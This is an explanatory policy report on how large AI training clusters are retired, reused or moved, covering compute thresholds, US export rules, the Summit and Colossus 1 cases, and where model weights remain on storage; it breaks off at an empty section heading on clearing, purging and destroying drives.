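# Governing the decommissioning, repurposing and relocation of large AI training clusters

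## What is a large AI training cluster, and what happens when it is retired, reused or moved?

A large AI training cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can train one model together, along with the servers, storage and cooling they depend on. Companies and public laboratories build these clusters at great expense and run them for some years, after which they may decommission, repurpose or relocate them. Decommissioning takes the cluster permanently out of service, and its parts may then be stored, sold or shredded. Repurposing keeps the hardware but changes what it is used for or whom it serves. Relocation moves chips or storage to another site, in the same country or abroad.

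Retiring, reusing or moving a cluster can leave a regulator unable to track powerful chips or the AI models stored alongside them. No government is known to have a general system for approving these steps. The closest existing guidance comes from export law, one detailed draft treaty, established practice for wiping drives, and the experience of other industries and disarmament inspectors with similar problems.

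### The parts of a cluster

A cluster gets its computing power from accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual point of reference is the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia. Each accelerator has its own fast memory beside it (80 gigabytes for the H100). Manufacturers mount several accelerators in one server, commonly eight for the H100, together with ordinary processors that send them work and, usually, a few local drives. A fast network connects the servers. Operators keep training data and saved work on shared storage, which consists of separate cabinets of drives that every server can reach.

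Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The chips repeatedly run the model on examples, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights slightly, often for weeks. Hardware fails during runs that long, so operators save checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with other training data, from which the run can resume. After training, chips load the weights and use the model to answer requests, which is called inference. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* contrasts training, an expensive one-time undertaking, with the round-the-clock demand of serving users.

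Describing training as "one-time" is a simplification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts any process that optimises a model's weights as training. This includes fine-tuning existing models, so a cluster used only for fine-tuning is still a training cluster under the treaty's definition. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

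Weights are also much less bulky than chips. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, would make a two-terabyte file. Holding that file in accelerator memory would take 25 H100s, but someone could carry it out of the building on one ordinary hard drive.

### How large is large?

To compare chips of different makes, a regulator needs a common unit. One H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of a single H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed with the bit length of the numbers:

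TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS counts trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and the formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The formula includes bit length because chips usually run faster on shorter numbers. A chip that doubles its speed when the bit length is halved has the same TPP at both lengths.

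The draft treaty, which no state has adopted, gives one example of a threshold. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity (a TPP of 253,184) or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on jobs together. States that joined would have to keep every such cluster in a declared facility, meaning a site they had reported and opened to inspection.

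Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the threshold based on how long so few chips would take to reach the draft's limits on training. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which supervision of training runs would begin, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level above which the draft would forbid them. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. The group calls its numbers best guesses and says the right threshold might be 8.

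Seventeen chips are not a large training cluster, but the low threshold matters here because it also covers fragments of large clusters. In the draft's example, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster. If one server is removed, the remaining two have exactly 16 chips and are not covered. The draft therefore forbids states from splitting up chips to escape the definition.

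### From installation to scrap

Chips are easiest to count when they arrive, new and in bulk. After that, the inventory changes. Technicians replace failed chips and drives with spares, and the failed parts are repaired, returned to the supplier or scrapped. Owners upgrade piecemeal, so one hall may hold several generations of chip. The whole cluster may later switch from training to inference, or from one tenant to another, without any servers being moved.

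Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that the largest cloud companies buy the newest accelerators, replace them as soon as the next generation appears, and move the old ones to another part of the organisation, where they may run services for customers. National laboratories handle disposal differently. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, told ITPro that the supplier of a big system normally has the right to dispose of it, often in return for a lower purchase price. Suppliers' finance arms then recycle the equipment, resell it, or strip it for spares to keep machines of the same age running. A duty placed only on the operator could therefore fail to cover the company that decides where the chips end up.

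The resale trade is large, but the figures for it lack detail. The manufacturer HPE told ITPro that its two renewal centres process about 4.3 million items a year and repurpose about 83% of them. Roughly half of those items are office equipment, and HPE did not report AI accelerators separately. HPE also has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells the renewal service.

Estimates of service life depend on what counts as the end of service. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that a modern supercomputer typically lasts five years. McIntosh-Smith recalled that three years was normal when he planned a machine a decade ago, and put the current average among the world's largest at five or even six. He says this increase applies only to traditional machines built on ordinary processors. New generations of accelerators now tend to arrive every year,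 which pushes owners to replace them sooner. But a chip that is no longer used for frontier training after a year or two can do other work for years, and good public numbers on this later use are scarce. The short refresh cycles quoted by disposal firms deserve less weight, because these firms earn money each time an owner replaces hardware.

### Summit: a machine taken apart

Summit was a government machine for open science at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, not a commercial AI cluster, but its operator documented its retirement unusually well. It entered service in June 2018 as the world's fastest supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* lists 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, 9,216 IBM processors and a power rating of 13 megawatts.

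The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operated Summit, had planned to run it for five years but kept it for another year. OLCF's director of science, Bronson Messer, explained in *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (OLCF, 2024) that Summit was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the country, many scientists wanted time on it, and the building would remain available. OLCF gave 108 more projects time on the machine. In the final month, only about 0.5% of its nodes were idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*. OLCF shut Summit down in November 2024, almost six and a half years after its debut. An earlier Oak Ridge machine, Titan, ran for seven years, according to OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020).

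So the processors were still in demand when they were retired, but Summit's shared file system, Alpine, was old and failing, and OLCF had to replace it to keep Summit running for the extra year. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes the disposal. Alpine filled 40 cabinets and held 250 petabytes on 32,494 hard drives. Workers pulled each drive by hand, put it in a locked bin and took it to a secure location, where a contractor's mobile shredder could destroy one every ten seconds. The work took under two months, including about 10,000 drives from other systems. In 2019, the laboratory's own staff had needed nine months for about 20,000 drives.

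The laboratory took this care because the data belonged to its users; none of it was classified. It had also moved the data to other storage systems, so the shredding destroyed only one set of copies. The replacement store, Alpine2, also remained after Summit was retired, and OLCF planned to reconfigure it for other work. OLCF's article covers storage and does not give a comparable account of what happened to Summit's 27,648 GPUs.

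### Colossus 1: a machine handed over

Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, got a new user and a new main use in 2026 while still in full working order and without being moved. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), dated 6 May, announced that the company would open the cluster, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs of three types, to a competitor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, within the month and use it to serve subscribers. SpaceX meanwhile moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

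The lease costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, and either party can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The arrangement has since grown. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports, citing an Anthropic filing of 10 November 2026, that the company had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. The fixed terms end in January and March 2027, and the 90-day notice applies from then on.

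Accounts of the motive differ. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by The Deep Dive, presents the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's engineers had struggled to use the site for Grok. According to the report, they faced delays linking it to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the ageing network and mixed chip generations added to their difficulties.

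A regulator would care which account is right, because Colossus 1's move to inference might be hard to undo if the cluster trains models badly, whereas if it was spare, SpaceX could have it training again a few months after giving notice. The evidence somewhat favours the second account, or at least does not rule it out. One campus could still train a model by itself even if three are hard to join, and SpaceXAI advertised the cluster for training as well as inference. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if his own companies needed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

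### What owners want, and what can go wrong

The Colossus lease shows how much the freedom to reuse hardware can be worth. At the full rate, waiting one month for a permit would have cost SpaceX $1.25 billion. The tenant gained too, because a new data centre of that size takes years to build. Even owners without a tenant have reason to clear out old chips, since newer ones would make better use of the floor space and electrical capacity, and selling the old ones offsets part of the purchase. Public laboratories benefit in similar ways on a smaller scale. Oak Ridge got an extra year of research out of Summit and puts the money from its scrap metal back into its budget. A rule requiring owners to destroy every retired chip would waste a lot of useful hardware.

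Still, chips can leave the record. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller groups of chips are easier to hide. If all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 were H100s, a seller could divide them into 13,750 lots of 16, none of which would be a covered cluster by itself. The drafters recognise that private buyers could assemble "loose" chips into an undeclared cluster. They ask states only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales, because they expect few chips to remain loose once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. That expectation depends on the rest of their treaty being in force, and there is much less reason to hold it in an open resale market.

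Weights can stay on the hardware because checkpoints accumulate on shared storage during training, and inference needs a copy of the weights wherever the model runs. When a cluster changes tenants, the outgoing developer's files must be removed before the new tenant arrives, and the new tenant's files must be removed when it leaves. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic still owns its models and data under the Colossus contracts. Ownership determines who has the right to a copy, but copies still have to be deleted from the drives.

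A cluster can also be restarted after its owner has declared it retired. Summit was running at nearly full load in its last month, and a machine in that condition that is switched off but left in its racks needs little more than power and cooling to start again. The draft treaty therefore counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until its technical body has certified their destruction. A cluster that has only moved from training to inference can return to training even more easily, because its chips never stopped running.

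## Which rules already apply to dismantling, repurposing or moving AI chips?

American export law comes closest to a binding rule on dismantling, repurposing or moving AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods, released an interim final rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. The rule has bound companies since its publication on 19 November, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

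Before November, a company based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to end that. It also requires a licence for certain changes of use and certain sales, both of which owners of ageing clusters make, though its summary does not address retiring clusters.

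### The 12-million threshold

The central provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations, which still apply to American chips after they leave the United States. A person needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries of a BIS list called Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

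BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but the arithmetic is short:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

So it takes 759 H100s to cross the line. National Law Review uses a slightly higher figure per chip and gets 758. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. By the same estimate, 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough, or four of the racks in which Nvidia sells 72 B300s as one unit.

That is a small part of a modern cluster such as Colossus 1, where it would be about a third of one per cent of the chips if they were all H100s. But 758 H100s is still 47 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16, and at the speed its drafters assumed, they would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

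An operator cannot avoid the BIS controls by splitting work between buildings, because BIS counts capacity across "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites with physical or digital network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The draft treaty sets a connection speed (25 gigabits a second between servers), whereas BIS describes how the sites operate together. BIS's description is harder to evade by buying a slightly slower cable, but also harder to apply, and the law firm expects companies to struggle with it.

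It is also unclear how to count customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one operator. Together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold, while each alone has about 1.6 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether the operator must combine their totals.

A smaller site can come under an older provision, section 744.23, which since 2023 has restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS now reads those words to cover cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. BIS says the words always had this meaning, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable.

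### When installed chips get a new use

Under US export law, an export sends an item out of the United States, and a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, so it can happen without the item moving.

A data centre in Germany that installs 2,000 H100s to serve European firms needs no licence under section 744.24. If it later wants to lease 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, the operator must have a licence before the lease begins, because that number exceeds the threshold. This applies even though the chips don't move or change owner. BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Whoever has the chips at the time must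 get the licence, even a company that had no part in importing them.

So a narrow prior-approval rule already exists for repurposing, and it depends on the customer. If the German operator's European tenant stops answering users' requests and starts training a new model on all 2,000 chips, section 744.24 does not apply to the change. A regulator worried about dangerous training would care a good deal about that change and perhaps less about the tenant's nationality.

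A data centre can also come under the rule if a permitted tenant trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies the company with models. Suppliers must therefore find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The duty still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

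Suppliers who deliver covered chips without needing a licence must also warn the recipient that giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP will require one, and that the party putting the chips to that use must obtain it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). An owner who sells a used cluster abroad also counts as a supplier and must give the buyer the same warning. The warning can reach later buyers if each seller is honest, but it gives BIS no record of where the chips went.

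Under one exemption, a data centre may serve restricted companies above the threshold if it does so only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and posts, and if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. But the chips that rank videos can usually train a language model as well. An operator who changed the software to do this would lose the exemption and need a licence, and the change would not be visible from outside the building. After the initial report, detecting a change of use depends on the data centre's own checks and, later, on investigators.

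Data centres that were already serving restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days to comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says the operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied. BIS decides case by case, so an operator cannot count on approval. Those who continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", but it is unclear what this adds. The transition clause refers to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining it, and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for an operator who continues as before. "Significant" probably means 12 million TPP, but lawyers who advise these companies are not treating the point as settled.

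WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, and BIS has now gone ahead without it. In its favour, BIS has written section 744.24 as a control on chips and how people use them, and export law has long restricted the end use of goods. That argument is weakest where the same owner keeps the same chips in the same building and only the tenant changes, which is also the case of most interest for repurposing.

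### Resale and relocation

A separate part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips, for any use, to five countries where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, but BIS's summary includes only the five.

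A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the licence as covering transfers "to or within" each country, so it can apply to used hardware resold without leaving the country. If a company in Malaysia sells its old H100s to another Malaysian company, the end user changes, which makes the sale an in-country transfer. Even the sale of one eight-chip server can require a licence, because the 12-million threshold in section 744.24 does not apply here.

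These controls apply to old chips as well as new ones, because the export list defines advanced chips by performance. It includes data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, about 30% of the H100's. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and is still covered. Most of the accelerators that large AI companies will retire in the next few years will therefore still be controlled when they reach the second-hand market.

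The five-country licence does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports come close to a running register of chips in the five countries, but the list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not easily tell whether 800 chips in one report are the same 800 that appear in another a year later. Because a transaction triggers the reporting duty, the reports do not cover chips that an owner scraps or puts into a warehouse.

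The table below shows how these provisions apply to a hypothetical owner of 1,000 H100s. In each case, no earlier licence ties the chips to a particular site, and no restricted company is involved unless one is named.

| What the owner does | Term in export law | Licence under the November rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ships the chips from Texas to a Malaysian buyer | Export | Yes |
| Moves them from Malaysia to its own site in Thailand | Re-export | Yes, unless the owner is American |
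| Sells them to another Malaysian company in Malaysia | Transfer (in-country) | Yes |
| Sells them in Malaysia to an American-owned company | Transfer (in-country) | No, but the seller must report |
| Leases them in Germany to a Chinese AI developer | Transfer (in-country) | Yes |
| Moves them between two of its own sites in Malaysia, for the same use | None | No |
| Sells or moves them within the United States | None | No |
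| Shreds them on site | None | No |

If a cluster moves across town but keeps the same owner and use, there is no transfer to license, even though an inspector would no longer find it at its old address. Section 744.24 does not cover clusters in the United States, because its wording concerns foreign countries. National Law Review's reading of the text implies that the section would not have applied when Colossus 1, in Memphis, changed its main user, even if the new tenant had been Chinese. The exclusion of US clusters is the rule's widest gap as a way to keep track of the world's biggest clusters, since a large share of them are in the United States.

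### Early evidence: the B300s for sale

Little more than a week after the rule became public, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips had come up for sale because of the new restrictions. Two anonymous people agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, and said the chips appeared to have been meant for data centres where Chinese companies would rent them. The sale talks concerned thousands of B300s. Section 744.24 covers a data centre once it has 223 B300s, so even 2,000 would be about nine times the threshold.

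If that account is right, some owners were trying to sell their chips within days of BIS restricting one use of them. This is a warning for anyone drafting an approval rule, because chips offered through a broker are harder to track than chips with a known owner and location. High prices in China add to the concern. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 rack selling for about $600,000 elsewhere recently fetched $2.8 million there. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a newspaper's interview with a Shenzhen vendor who said he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

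The evidence is thin, though. Duhamel runs a marketplace and benefits from publicity for it. He could point to one seller that gave the rule as its reason. Nobody has published counts of listings before and after 16 November, and Mint found no confirmed buyers. Nvidia declined to comment.

Another possible cause is a limit that Nvidia set before the rule appeared. It told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The limit applied to new contracts, so a company that had ordered B300s for Chinese tenants it had not yet signed would have needed other customers even without the rule. Rental prices do not distinguish between the two causes. An index by the firm Liquid Compute shows the price of a B300 falling about 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, but that fall is measured from late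 October, some weeks before the rule.

Many of these chips may also never have run. Handling stock that a buyer ordered for a cancelled project is different from dismantling a cluster whose drives are full of another company's data. The episode is better evidence of how fast owners respond to a restriction than of what happens to old machines.

### What the United States has repealed

The same November rule removed two controls that would have affected decommissioning more directly. Both were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have set licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally deleted most of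 it.

One deleted entry on the export list, 4E091, covered the private weights of the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Under it, an owner who moved a storage cabinet abroad with such weights still on the drives would have been exporting two controlled items, the hardware and the weights. The list now has no entry for the weights themselves. General prohibitions remain, such as the one on knowingly helping a foreign weapons programme, but they would rarely affect a company moving its own checkpoints between its own sites. Oddly, BIS still licenses the movement of a server in Malaysia because someone might use it to train an advanced model, but it has withdrawn the control written for the trained model.

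The other deletion was the Data Center Validated End User programme. BIS had set it up in 2024 so that a trusted operator abroad could pass one thorough review and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to keep records for the government, accept on-site reviews by American officials and report changes to the facts its approval was based on. The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the programme and gave companies approved for a particular country their own TPP allowance there.

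The Bureau of Industry and Security made the owner of the chips responsible for applying. It acknowledged in its guidance to applicants that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage the digital security and use the machines. Making the chip owner responsible works well when chips are retired, because a landlord or tenant may be gone by the time the hardware leaves. It would not by itself solve the problem at public laboratories, where the supplier often has the right to dispose of the system.

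The validated end user programme for data centres was voluntary, and operators accepted inspections in exchange for faster deliveries. That incentive works while an operator wants more chips, but not when it is closing down. The data centre programme no longer exists, though BIS still runs a general validated end user programme.

At home, the United States for a time planned to register large clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a network of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. At an H100's 16-bit speed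 that is about 101,000 chips:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000

Only a few sites were near that size at the time, and a company could have stayed below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two separate halls. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order covered acquiring, developing and possessing a cluster, but did not mention selling, dismantling or switching one off. An official comparing successive reports might have noticed that a cluster had disappeared from one address, or that one of the same size had appeared at another, but only afterwards. Any later approval rule would still need to start with reports like these, because a regulator cannot judge a plan to remove chips without knowing how many were there.

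### Bills on chip location, and Malaysia's plans

Members of Congress have proposed a technical remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require exported advanced chips to include a way to check their location. The version introduced in 2025 would also require licensed exporters to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at the location named in the licence application, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. That would be a real change for relocation, because BIS could then learn of a move within one country even if the owner stayed the same.

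The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Chip tracking was still among the Senate's proposals on 17 November, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Being in the defence bill gives the measure a better chance than most, because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but negotiators often drop provisions before it passes.

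Private contracts have moved faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia now requires data-centre companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software if they want to join its partner programme. Nvidia has no duty to a regulator to enforce this condition, and it has less leverage over a firm that has stopped buying from it.

Malaysia stands out among the five countries because its government has started to act on its own. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. It also reminded traders that they must give 30 days' notice before moving goods out of the country, even unlisted ones, if they know or suspect the goods will be misused. These measures cover chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips that change owners within the country.

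The trade minister went further in November 2026 and said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This duty had been announced but was not yet in force. Requiring both figures is sensible. Import figures would give officials an initial count of chips, and they would have reason to visit a data centre that reports 2,000 accelerators but draws only enough power for 500. They would still need the visit to learn whether chips were missing, since low power use could equally mean that machines were idle.

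### Laws on AI models

The main AI statutes regulate models and the companies that develop them. They contain no procedure for retiring hardware, but their security requirements indirectly affect how companies retire it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice promise to maintain their security measures until they have published a model's weights or securely deleted them. A signatory that sold a storage cabinet containing readable checkpoints would break that promise. But it could sell the empty cabinet and the chips to any buyer, including one the Act doesn't cover, without telling the EU's AI Office.

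California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. A careful developer would include the disposal of drives, but the statute does not require it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on developers of frontier models. Such laws impose no duties on a company for owning chips and renting them out, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic at Colossus 1.

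### Local law and waste law

Some American counties and towns have rules on "decommissioning" data centres, but they use the word to mean clearing the site. Before they allow construction, they require the developer to file a decommissioning plan and provide a bond or other financial guarantee, a practice borrowed from wind and solar farms. The plan sets out who will remove the structures, fuel tanks and cooling equipment and what condition the land must be in afterwards. If the owner abandons the site, the local government can use the guarantee to pay for the work.

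These rules are meant to deal with large, specialised buildings that nobody wants. One building in Hartford stood empty for 18 years. While a building is empty, the town loses tax revenue and the neighbours live beside a decaying structure, whatever it once contained. Servers concern a zoning board less, because they have resale value and the owner will usually remove them without being told to. A site can therefore meet every local condition, with the slab broken up and grass sown over it, while its chips are in an unknown warehouse and its drives have gone to a dealer with the data still on them.

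Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, the treaty on international shipments of waste, has required the importing country's consent before electronic waste such as shredded circuit boards crosses a border, even if the waste is not hazardous. The United States has never ratified the convention. For member countries, the procedure involves notice, a waiting period and a document that accompanies the shipment. It applies only to waste, and working equipment sold for further use generally does not count as waste. The owner of a working eight-chip server can therefore avoid the procedure by showing that the server still runs.

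## Where do model weights remain in hardware, and how can they be removed?

A used eight-chip server can reach its next owner with a complete AI model still on its drives. The accelerators are less of a concern because their memory loses its contents once the power is off. Most of the weights in a cluster are on ordinary drives and tapes, and an owner who wants to retire or hand over the cluster has to find the weights before anyone can remove them.

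### Where the copies are

| Place | Does the data survive loss of power? | Who usually controls the device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator memory | No | The owner of the chips, or a tenant who rents whole servers |
| Host memory (the working memory of a server's ordinary processors) | No | The same |
| Local solid-state drives | Yes | The owner of the servers, or the supplier once a failed drive goes back under warranty |
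| Shared checkpoint storage | Yes | Whoever runs the storage system, which may be a landlord or cloud company |
| Backups and archives | Yes | The model's developer or a storage contractor, often at another site |

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), known as SP 800-88, is the main American reference on wiping data. Its July 2025 public draft advises most organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the current revision that September.

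When a cluster changes tenants without shutting down, the outgoing tenant's weights can stay in memory until other data overwrites them. Restarting every server solves this. Traces can last for seconds or minutes after the power goes off, and longer if someone chills the memory, but only someone with physical access to the servers could exploit them. Crashes are a more likely problem, because some servers save the contents of host memory to a local drive when the system fails, and that copy remains after a restart.

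Local drives are easy to overlook because they are small compared with the shared storage. Operators may keep weights on them so that a server can restart quickly. A cluster of 220,000 accelerators, with eight per server, would have 27,500 servers, each of which might contain all or part of a model.

Archives may be retired on a different schedule from the cluster. Summit's Alpine file system was for temporary data, and Oak Ridge's users had stored over 160 petabytes in a separate archive, according to OLCF's *Alpine*. OLCF planned to retire that archive in early 2025, months after it shredded Alpine's drives.

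Drives also leave service one at a time, long before a cluster retires. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Collection of Disk Failure Events from Alpine* lists 3,766 failures between January 2019 and December 2023, about two a day and equal to more than a tenth of Alpine's drives. Owners commonly exchange failed drives under warranty, and Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive that will not be returned as outside the owner's control.

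### One drive or thirteen chips

Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks a trillion-weight model to one terabyte. Alpine's drives had 10 terabytes each, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer*, so each had room for ten such models. Running the model takes more hardware, because the chips must have all the weights in memory:

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5

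So an operator needs at least 13 H100s, plus some memory for working data. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, just too few to count as a covered chip cluster under the draft treaty. A threshold meant to cover training can therefore exclude the hardware that runs a finished model, which is a reason to control the storage as well as the chips.

A checkpoint that can restart a training run is larger than the weights alone. If it stores a 32-bit copy of each weight and two more 32-bit numbers used to adjust it, the checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a trillion weights. Someone who only wants to use the model can discard the extra numbers and reduce each weight to 8 bits, usually with little loss of quality.

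### What counts as hardware that holds weights

No law or standard is known to define hardware that holds model weights. A regulator could use wording like this, which is only an illustration:

*A device holds model weights from the time someone stores any part of an unpublished model's weights on it until loss of power, purging or destruction removes them.*

Purging is erasure that even a specialist laboratory cannot reverse. The definition depends on a device's history, so an operator can apply it without reading the drive. If the history is unknown, the operator would have to treat the drive as holding weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly presume that storage contains data as sensitive as the system it came from. "Unpublished" excludes models that anyone can download, since wiping one copy would not make them unavailable.

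The wording "any part" covers fragments because large storage systems split each file across many drives (striping), so one drive might contain only a thousandth of a model. If fragments did not count, an operator could ship a whole storage system abroad one drive at a time.

A drive that contains only encrypted weights is harder to classify, but it should count as holding weights for as long as any copy of its key exists. A thief can't use the weights without the key, but a regulator is also concerned with the owner, who has it. The owner could ship the drive to another country, email the key later and have a working copy of the model there. Once every copy of the key is gone, the drive no longer holds weights, provided nobody ever stored unencrypted weights on it. Operators would still have good reason to encrypt, because an encrypted drive is safer in transit and they can take it out of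 the category in under a second by erasing the key.

### Clear, purge and destroy

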